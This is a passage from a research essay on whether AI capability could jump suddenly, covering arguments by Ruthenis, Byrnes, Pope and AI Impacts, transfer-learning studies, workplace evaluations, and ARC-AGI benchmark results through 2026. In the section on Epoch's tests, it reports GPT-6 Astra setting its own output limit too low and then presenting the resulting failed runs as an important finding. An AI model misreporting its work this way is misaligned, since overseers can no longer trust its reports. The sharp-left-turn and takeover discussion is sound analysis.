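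The supplement suggests that a model three or four times larger might be enough. By its figures, one of them unofficial, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is equivalent to five or six increases of that size. The models improved a great deal, but no single increase had an effect like the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

Another difficulty is that the human leap did not come soon after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, as Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so brains alone can't explain later achievements such as the moon landing.

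The AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes the leap to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas people pass on some of what they learn. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Genetic evolution makes one update in that time. Even if only a ten-thousandth of the learning survived, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and progress sped up sharply once learning could accumulate across generations.

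Pope argues that AI has no comparable bottleneck left to remove. Developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so they have no billionfold waste of learning to eliminate. The figure of 100,000 is very rough, because it treats an update in a brain as worth at least as much as one in evolution. Young animals also learn by imitating their parents, so the bottleneck was never complete.

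Byrnes objects, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), that cultural progress requires people to pick out good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. Language models can take in and produce ideas very quickly, but those available when Byrnes wrote could not permanently drop a belief after finding it was wrong.

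Pope's explanation can also support the opposite conclusion. A language model loses what it worked out in a conversation unless somebody saves it, so it is in much the same position as Pope's animals. If this is the same bottleneck, removing it might cause a similar leap. So far the effect looks smaller, since even the best agent in the tests by Asawa and colleagues achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

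Christiano answers that natural selection wasn't favouring skill at science or technology. AI Impacts infers that with different selection, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains could have been like humans but somewhat less capable. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an online discussion of this answer, identifies what is probably the crux, which is whether AI researchers would overlook simple changes that would greatly improve their systems. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture almost certainly exist, since human ancestors went through some. But evolution has no foresight, while researchers look for such improvements for a living, so the chimpanzee is weak evidence that they would miss one.

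### Generality that works only when complete

Ruthenis thinks general intelligence has a sharp threshold, as universal computation does. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The features that make a computer universal are few and simple, but a machine that lacks one of them can be far more limited. A pocket calculator can multiply but can't run a chess program, however much time it has.

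The argument starts from the claim that people can understand anything mathematics can describe, limited only by memory and time. They do this by inventing abstractions to reason with, such as treating a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. Each new level of abstraction follows different rules from the one below, so nobody can supply a system with every abstraction in advance, and a general system must be able to invent its own. Ruthenis regards this ability as either present or absent, and concludes that no system can be partly general.

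On this view, the language models of 2023 only looked general. A model can do sums with an invented word such as "vulpnftj" once somebody gives the word a value, but it may be using a routine from training that has a blank for the variable's name. Ruthenis suggests that models do everything this way, with broader routines for solving equations or imitating an author. Training creates the routines, and the model can't add new ones afterwards.

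As evidence that people are fully general, Ruthenis says that nobody has yet found anything people can't model. Octopuses, for instance, don't carry out successful plans that zoologists can't understand. This is weak evidence, because people might not notice a pattern that was beyond them.

Several readers challenged the comparison with computers in the comments on Ruthenis's essay. One pointed out that universality is a very low bar. Even a row of cells can be universal when each cell switches on or off based only on its own state and its two neighbours'. If minds are similar, neural networks may have crossed the threshold in the 1990s and improved steadily since. Ruthenis replied that a universal component also needs a large stock of concepts and rules of thumb to work on, since otherwise the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have succeeded. This reply weakens the case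 for a sudden change, because a stock of concepts can grow gradually.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that universality is all or nothing but did not expect a jump when a system reached it. Shah thought the complexity and generality of what the system had learned would probably rise smoothly past the threshold, and found it plausible that language models had already passed it.

### Whether the jump would stop at human level

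Shah also asked whether any humans have this all-or-nothing property. If they do, a machine could have it and still be no better than a person at taking over the world. The jump might end at or below human level, which would give researchers time to study the system before building a stronger one.

Ruthenis answered that nearly all people have general intelligence, but that brain size and limited control over their instincts hold them back. A machine need not have these limits. Developers would probably also train it past human level without noticing, because a weak general intelligence would behave much like a very capable system that lacks general intelligence. Since language models can already do so much, Ruthenis expects that adding the missing ability would make them strongly superhuman almost at once.

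Shah suggested adding computing power very slowly, so that a mildly superhuman system would appear before a dangerous one. Ruthenis accepted that this could work in principle but thought it too risky without much better tools for examining what happens inside a model.

The argument for a sharp threshold has a gap. If a weak general intelligence looks like an ordinary system, crossing the threshold produces no jump on any outside measure. The visible jump comes later, as the new ability gains computing power and control over the rest of the system, so how sudden it looks depends partly on how quickly developers add resources.

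It also makes the threshold hard to test. Shah proposed removing a whole field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training data, then giving the model the problems that led people to invent that field. Ruthenis worried that a system might make an easy discovery by combining known ideas, while most people would fail to make a hard one.

Progress since then has weakened the claim that language models lack something essential. One commenter pointed out that logic, strategy games, language and art had each seemed to need a general core until AI managed them without one. In 2023, Ruthenis took the lack of scientific breakthroughs as a sign that models only produced variations on what people already knew. AI has since proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures, including some that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). AI may have crossed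 the threshold in the meantime, but if so, its other abilities did not obviously leap as well. If such difficult proofs don't need a general core, the core matters less than Ruthenis thought.

Mathematics may be a special case because, as Byrnes points out, software can check a formal proof perfectly, while no program can perfectly judge a military strategy or a business plan. People developed mathematics without such software, by judging for themselves which ideas made sense. A better test of Byrnes's view would be whether AI can make open-ended progress in fields where software can't check the answers.

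### One missing insight

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all learn in more or less the same way. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex does it. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple way of learning remains to be discovered. In his view, language models lack it, and huge amounts of data, computing power and engineering make up for that.

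A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at it within hours, without needing a new type of brain. Byrnes expects that an AI that learns the same way would pick up industrial design or robotics without anyone adapting it first. Discovering how to build such an AI would then improve performance on many tasks at once.

Byrnes also expects the change to be very quick. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would have enough computing power to train an AI as capable as a person. He thinks it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, which would outthink people in almost every field. In 2025 he wrote that the discovery itself was probably 5 to 25 years away.

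He expects such a short gap because the new AI would not learn mainly by imitation. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing. An AI that had to work out language and everything else for itself would not impress anyone until it had overcome most of the obstacles. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it.

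Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that general intelligence may need many parts, of which AI lacks only one or two. If the missing parts are long-term memory and continual learning, for example, something might suddenly "click" when a laboratory adds them.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies, but he gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of simple ideas that came surprisingly late. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize, so a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. But AI's recent proofs of other conjectures count against his expectation that language models would remain research aids like search engines. Language models might also help find the missing way of learning, which would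 make its discovery part of the existing trend.

A commenter who replied to Byrnes raised a more serious objection, based on Christiano's argument that a weaker version usually comes first. Developers could combine an early form of the new method with language models and run it on far more hardware than a graphics card. The commenter expected such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple method can also take a long time to improve. Thirty pages could explain the core of modern language models, but developers took years to get them to their present level. Even AlphaZero, by the commenter's estimate, needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

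Byrnes had already argued that gradual progress needs a bottleneck, something that allows impressive results but prevents superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be. The commenter suggests efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, and reducing that would take time. This seems more likely than an immediate leap, because early versions of most technologies are inefficient. But we can't rule out Byrnes's scenario while nobody knows how the brain learns.

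### Other arguments for a jump

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a sudden jump several years before most of these essays appeared. Its list includes the chimpanzee argument and the idea that intelligence might be a single simple algorithm. The table gives the main arguments not yet covered here, except self-improvement.

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Small differences in brain size seem to produce large differences in ability, so more hardware might too. | If hardware were such a cheap way to improve, developers would already be using a great deal of it. |
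| Once one AGI exists, developers can quickly run a huge number of copies. | Each copy replaces slightly worse software, unless the first AGI was already a jump. |
| AlphaZero's mastery of several games may itself have been a jump. | One case would say little about where to expect the next. |
| A system that can fully replace a person will be far better than people at some things. | People can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers do with satellite navigation. |
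| A machine slightly better than people might suddenly become much more valuable. | People vary in skill, and the machine's advantage varies from task to task. |

The reply about satellite navigation doesn't always work. A driver who is steering by hand can't use a computer's fast reactions, so that advantage might appear all at once when the computer takes over.

Another argument is that steady technical progress could cross a point where its value jumps, as when a boat becomes good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes 100 times more useful if its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly 100 times as much to make one, so bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers get for their money would hardly change. This reply assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold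 is, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows this for AI.

AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing but left the question open. Most of them give reasons a jump would be larger if one happened, but don't explain why one would happen. The missing-insight argument offers an explanation, so the case for a sharp threshold depends heavily on whether Byrnes is right about the brain.

### A threshold in learning and a runaway in research

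A threshold in learning doesn't require AI to improve itself. Soares says explicitly that this isn't what he means by a sharp left turn, since people outdid other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort spent on improving AI}}{\text{difficulty of improving it}}$$

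In a runaway, AI systems do more and more of the research, so the top of the fraction grows. At Byrnes's threshold, the bottom of the fraction shrinks, and the same researchers suddenly achieve much more. Byrnes's 30 person-years of work would take a team of 15 two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI increasingly automates AI research, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Even 10,000 people would need 200 years to do two million person-years of work, so rapid progress would depend on AI doing most of it.

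Ruthenis's version combines the two, because a system that can invent abstractions could also improve through its own thinking. Shah replied that AI already helps researchers build better AI, and saw no clear reason why the new feedback would be much more powerful. Shah added that the jump would be in the rate of progress, not in ability itself.

People watching for signs of AGI could see a runaway coming if AI were doing a growing share of research, but the small team in Byrnes's scenario might reach its threshold before AI had taken over much of the research.

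## How much language models reuse what they learn

Ruthenis and Byrnes think language models lack something that general intelligence requires. People who expect gradual progress think the models already have a weak but growing general ability. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by measuring how much training on some tasks helps a model with others. The clearest measurements come from small models that researchers trained themselves. Evidence about the most capable models is harder to interpret because outsiders don't know what those models trained on.

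### From English to Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much ordinary text helps a model learn the programming language Python. They trained some models on Python alone, starting from random weights. Others learned first from 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and then from Python. A third group began with an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Python programs contain some English, in comments and function names, but are otherwise very different from prose.

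The study measures transfer in characters of Python. Suppose a pretrained model is trained on 1 million characters of Python and then predicts new Python as well as a model of the same size trained from scratch on 51 million. The *effective data transferred* is the 50 million characters that pretraining replaced. This is Taylor and Stone's time to threshold, with the pretrained model's performance as the threshold.

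When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_T$ is the effective data transferred, $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of weights, excluding those that only represent tokens and their positions. For models pretrained on text, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula multiplies 19,000 by 300,000 to the power 0.18 (9.7) and by 40 million to the power 0.38 (774). The result is about 142 million characters, or 475 times as much Python as the model saw. The paper's graph shows about 1,000 times for this case, roughly double the formula's result, but the formula still describes the overall pattern well over a more than ten-thousandfold range of model sizes.

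The table applies the formula to some other cases. For the mixed pretraining, $k$ is 210,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.096.

| Pretraining | Weights | Python seen (characters) | Python replaced (characters) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| Text | 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| Text | 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million | 1,138 |
| Text and other code | 40 million | 300,000 | 546 million | 1,818 |

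The ratio falls from 475 to 72 with ten times as much Python. Earlier learning helps most when new data are scarce, as Thrun also found with photographs. Pretraining on a mix of text and other programming languages replaced almost four times as much Python as pretraining on text alone, presumably because those languages have more in common with Python.

A model with ten times as many weights got 2.4 times as much benefit from the same kind of pretraining. Models trained only on a small amount of Python stopped improving with size, while pretrained models kept improving. Transfer therefore grew smoothly with scale in this experiment, as people who expect gradual progress would predict.

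Some of the benefit might have come from Python already in the ordinary text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much real Python to the pretraining. If Python already in the text had explained the original result, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python. The effective amount instead rose 4.5-fold, which suggests that most of the original benefit came from the rest of the text.

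The ratios leave out the pretraining itself, as did most of the methods Taylor and Stone surveyed. In the first case in the table, 24 billion characters of English text replaced 142 million characters of Python, or about 170 characters of English for each character of Python. Pretraining on that much English makes sense only if it also helps with many other tasks, as Baxter's formula assumes.

Pretraining could also hurt performance. When there was plenty of Python to train on, models with 1 million weights did better if they were trained from scratch. Small pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size would normally need. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, since the weights seem to lose some of their ability to absorb new information. They didn't look for a way to prevent it, and larger models may behave differently.

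*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added a term for the limits of pretraining. With the exponents renamed, its formula for the loss on the new data is

$$L = (A\,p^{-a} + G)\,f^{-b} + E$$

Here $p$ is the amount of pretraining, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. $G$ is the *transfer gap*, which stays the same however long pretraining continues. Suppose the pretraining term $A\,p^{-a}$ is 1, and a developer does enough extra pretraining to halve it. If $G$ is 0.1, the total in brackets falls by 45%. If $G$ is 4, it falls by only 10%, and the developer would do better to collect more data on the new task. When the study fitted the formula to a model with 2.8 billion weights, the gap varied widely between datasets, so a large benefit from English to Python doesn't imply a similar benefit elsewhere. According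 to the study, a different formula might fit better.

### Reinforcement learning in mathematics and code

Neither formula covers reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Few jobs have such answers, so it matters a lot whether the gains transfer to other fields.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues first tested more than 20 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields. But their developers had trained them in different ways, so this comparison couldn't explain why.

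The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems. Copies trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over well to other fields, while those trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at general tasks. Imitation also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards answers the model can already produce, whereas imitation pushes it towards somebody else's way of writing.

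Cheng, Hao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), used 92,000 problems with checkable answers from six fields to train Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when the training problems came from other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they trained on problems of the same type.

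The difference seems to depend on pretraining. Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and much less of the other three. When reinforcement learning on mathematics improves a model's performance in science, some of the gain may come from better use of what it learned in pretraining. That is still transfer, but it gives less reason to expect gains in a field that pretraining barely covered. Both studies also used models that are small by the standards of late 2026.

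The most capable models are similarly uneven, though the evidence doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and publishes versions for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on a test covering 11 fields, but judged it bad at software engineering. If skill in mathematics carried over completely to programming, the best model at one should usually be the best at the other. However, the gaps on Epoch's index are small,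 and a model that leads in one field is usually strong in the other.

### A written procedure for a family of tasks

A system can also reuse what it has learned without changing its weights. *Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillTransferBench, which tests whether a procedure learned on one task works on similar ones. An agent practises on a single task and writes a "skill", a set of instructions that may include scripts and reference files. The researchers then freeze the skill and give it to a copy of the model that has no memory of the practice. This copy attempts other tasks from the same family, and the researchers compare its score with that of a copy without the skill.

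In one family of tasks, an agent must find the wrong figure in a financial report. The reports differ in their structure, the type of error and the precision required. During practice, one agent looked for inconsistencies using general arithmetic and flagged four figures, only one of which was wrong. It then used accounting relationships instead and identified the error. A fresh copy of the agent with the finished skill passed every check on a cash-flow report it had not seen.

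The benchmark has 408 tasks in 35 families, ranging from repairing databases to editing spreadsheets. The main results come from 155 unseen tasks in 22 families. Qwen3.7 Plus practiced and took the tests, and a stronger model, Qwen3.7 Max, acted as the expert. The score is the average percentage of checks passed, with each family counting equally.

| How the model got its skill | Score |
|---|---|
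| No skill | 72.3 |
| The expert wrote it | 72.8 |
| The learner wrote it, with advice after practice | 74.8 |
| Software extracted lessons from records of attempts (Trace2Skill) | 76.1 |
| The learner wrote it, with advice at regular intervals during practice | 80.1 |
| The learner wrote it, with advice during practice on unresolved questions | 80.5 |

The best method gained 8.2 points out of a possible 27.7, or about 30%. This is close to the 25% that the best agent gained in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, although the tasks differed. The share of tasks on which the model passed every check rose from 32.5% to 50.8%.

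Skills written by the expert alone barely helped, even though the expert was the stronger model. In finance, they lowered scores by 5.5 points, which is negative transfer. Advice helped most when the learner could test it while still working on the problem. A procedure that works on one task may fail on the next, and the learner has to try it to find out where it fails.

Some of the gain may come from how Zhu and colleagues chose the tasks. They left out families in which the model already got almost everything right, so the remaining 22 had more room for improvement. On a set of ten families, the best method in the table gained 4.5 points with the Qwen models, 2.5 with DeepSeek's and 7.4 with Kimi's.

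The transfer was also between similar tasks. Before writing a skill, the learner could read a description of what the tasks in the family had in common and how they might vary. The benchmark does not test whether a procedure for repairing databases helps with accounts. It shows that current models can turn experience into reusable knowledge within a narrow type of work, if someone has already defined that type.

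### Epoch's own work

In a real job, nobody sorts the tasks into families first. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on work that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index.

Epoch's report on an earlier round, in October, gives more detail about what goes wrong. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

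*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The remaining 35% may contain the harder requirements, so the score doesn't mean that automation is about two-thirds complete. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

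Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

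### Poor transfer or missing context

These failures could mean that the models are bad at applying what they know to unfamiliar work, or that they lacked information employees pick up over months, such as which charts an editor rejected last spring and why.

Missing context is a poor explanation for the experiment. GPT-6 Astra had chosen the limit itself, and anyone who knows how language models work should suspect the limit when so many answers are missing. The model almost certainly had that knowledge from its training but didn't use it. The case of the chart is less clear. The examples showed what a good chart looked like, but an employee would also have had comments on earlier drafts. Many capable newcomers would fail too if Epoch judged them on a first draft and didn't let them ask questions.

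Another benchmark supplies far more context. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes projects that would take several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of source files, including emails, meeting transcripts and messages between colleagues. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half the requirements.

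The 3% is less bad than it sounds, because a model that met each of a task's 20 independent requirements 84% of the time would meet all 20 on only about 3% of tasks. The 31 tasks on which every model fell below half are more worrying, because they suggest that supplying the information isn't enough. However, the models may have failed to find the right files rather than failed to apply what was in them.

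Games provide a cleaner test because the model doesn't have to discover office customs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complicated board game to test whether a model improves with experience. Epoch concluded that AI struggles to do so.

Results from a video game are more encouraging. Slay the Spire is a strategy game nearly ten years old, so models have probably read a great deal about it. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players. Models know less about the sequel, which came out in 2026, but GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at that game's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for the best players.

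GPT-6 Astra achieved 37% of the best humans' success rate at the newer game, compared with 20% at the older one. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so this doesn't show that the model plays the new game better. But its ability didn't depend on having memorised advice about the old one. The two games are closely related, and much of what a player learns in one should be useful in the other. Measuring the transfer would require a similar model that had never read about the original.

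The models Epoch tested probably failed sometimes because they lacked information and sometimes because they didn't use information they had. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by repeating a failed task with the missing correspondence and corrections added. If the work then met the standard, missing context was the problem, but if the model made the same kind of mistake again, more context would be unlikely to help.

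### One general ability or many fields in turn

The same evidence supports two descriptions of recent progress. Models may have a single general ability that is growing and improving their performance in every field. Alternatively, developers may be covering one field after another, so that a model looks general once they have covered enough of them.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, comes close to the first description. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" that. He says it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. This is one experienced user's judgement. His definition also measures performance instead of learning, so a model could meet it through either kind of progress.

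Rising average scores don't show how much models reuse what they learn, either. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and web design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result has risen from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase may come from better harnesses. Even if it all came from the model, it could reflect small gains in every kind of project or large gains in a few.

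A new model may be better at law, biology and programming all at once because the three share a general ability, or because its developer bought new training data for each. Improvement in all three is therefore not enough to show that the model reuses what it learns. The most informative fields are ones that no developer has worked on, which is part of the reason tests such as ARC-AGI use unfamiliar puzzles. Added training data is an unlikely explanation for improvement in such a field, as long as the field really was left out of training.

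Hernandez and colleagues provide the best evidence for a general ability, because they controlled the training data and larger models still gained more from text that wasn't about the new task. Reinforcement learning in mathematics can also improve performance in other areas, which supports the same conclusion. The evidence that models rely on training that covers each kind of task comes mostly from less familiar fields. Models needed separate training for logic puzzles and tables, and a separate skill for each task family in SkillTransferBench. At Epoch, models first reached the required standard on one basic chart-making task, which Epoch then removed from the test and partly automated. They still couldn't do the harder design work to that standard.

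Baxter's formula, $m = a + b/n$, suggests how both descriptions could be partly right. Even if pretraining has made the shared term, $b/n$, tiny, each field still requires its own examples, $a$. A general ability would then explain why a model can make a reasonable attempt at almost anything, and coverage would explain why it reaches a professional standard in some fields years before others.

This fits the evidence better than either description alone, and it suggests that more pretraining will not be enough. Once $b/n$ is small, extra tasks save very little, and further progress depends on reducing $a$. Developers can reduce $a$ one field at a time by supplying training data, which would make progress gradual. A better way of learning might reduce it in every field at once, as Byrnes expects.

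## Tests of learning on unfamiliar puzzles: ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

If developers can raise scores by training on one field after another, a test of learning needs tasks they haven't prepared for. François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 for this reason, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026. The best AI systems now score above 90% on all three, but scores on the newest depend heavily on what the system can remember between moves.

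### Three kinds of puzzle

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several shapes on a black background, and the second contains only the largest of them. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

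ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid, but its puzzles involve more steps. For example, a small key in one corner might pair numbers of holes with colours. The solver must notice the key, count the holes in every shape, recolour the shapes to match and delete any shape that the key doesn't cover. Each puzzle takes people about five minutes on average. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles in trials, and every puzzle in the test was solved by at least two of them.

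ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A game might show a patterned block in a maze and an empty outline elsewhere. The player would have to discover that the keys move the block, that crossing a white tile rotates it, and that the level ends when the block fits the outline. A later level might add tiles that change the block's colour, so the player would have to combine the new rule with the old ones.

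The designers tried to make the games as different from each other as possible. For a pair of games, they compared one program that could solve both with two separate programs joined together. If the single program was at least 50% shorter, the games probably had too much in common. This comparison is a practical version of the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition.

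### Scoring by the number of actions

To set a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize has ten members of the public try each game without having seen it before. For each level, it ranks those who finished by how few actions they used and takes someone near the middle as the baseline, such as the third best of five.

ARC Prize (2026) announced at launch that humans score 100%, meaning people can complete every game. A typical person scores much less, because some people don't finish and many who finish use more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

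If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the system took, its score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that uses fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. An unfinished level scores zero.

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 5 times as many | 4% |
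| 3 times | 11% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 1.5 times | 44% |
| The same number | 100% |

Squaring makes the score rise steeply near human level. Cutting the number of actions from 3 times the baseline to 2.5 times raises the score from 11% to 16%, but an equal cut from 1.5 times to the baseline raises it from 44% to 100%.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. A system that completes only the first two levels, using twice as many actions as people, scores 5%. It would score 25% if it completed all five with twice as many actions, and 100% if it completed them with the same number as people. The official test stops a system once it uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so an overall score below 1% means the system rarely got past the opening levels.

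### From hand-written search to reasoning models

For years, neither larger language models nor special-purpose programs came close to human scores on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape. Most of the leading programs worked similarly for the next three years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable language model, scored only 5% in 2024.

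In the 2024 competition, a method called test-time training produced a large improvement, to 53.5%. Before answering a puzzle, the program briefly trains its network on that puzzle's examples, so the network's weights change for each new task.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better still in December 2024. It scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The test had 100 private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, an advantage that people taking the test for the first time don't have.

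ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles hard again. The winners of its 2025 competition, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, scored 24%. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on computer-generated puzzles, then trained it again on each test puzzle's examples. According to ARC Prize, this cost 20 cents a puzzle.

A year later, four teams passed the 85% needed for the competition's grand prize (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Commercial models had reached that level a few months earlier, with GPT-5.6 scoring 92.5% in July, but they can't compete because ARC Prize requires entries to be open source and to run without internet access.

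Better free models probably explain much of the improvement between the two competitions. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit on the competition's hardware. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another part of the system checked and revised their answers. Frieder concludes that the score came from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

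### ARC-AGI-3 during 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both harnesses. The *standard harness* is meant to treat every company's model alike and carries forward the notes the model saves. The *provider adapter* uses the company's own software to preserve the model's reasoning between moves, and condenses long conversations instead of discarding the oldest part. The table combines results from ARC Prize with some that Faisal reports.

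| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness can change which of two models scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter.

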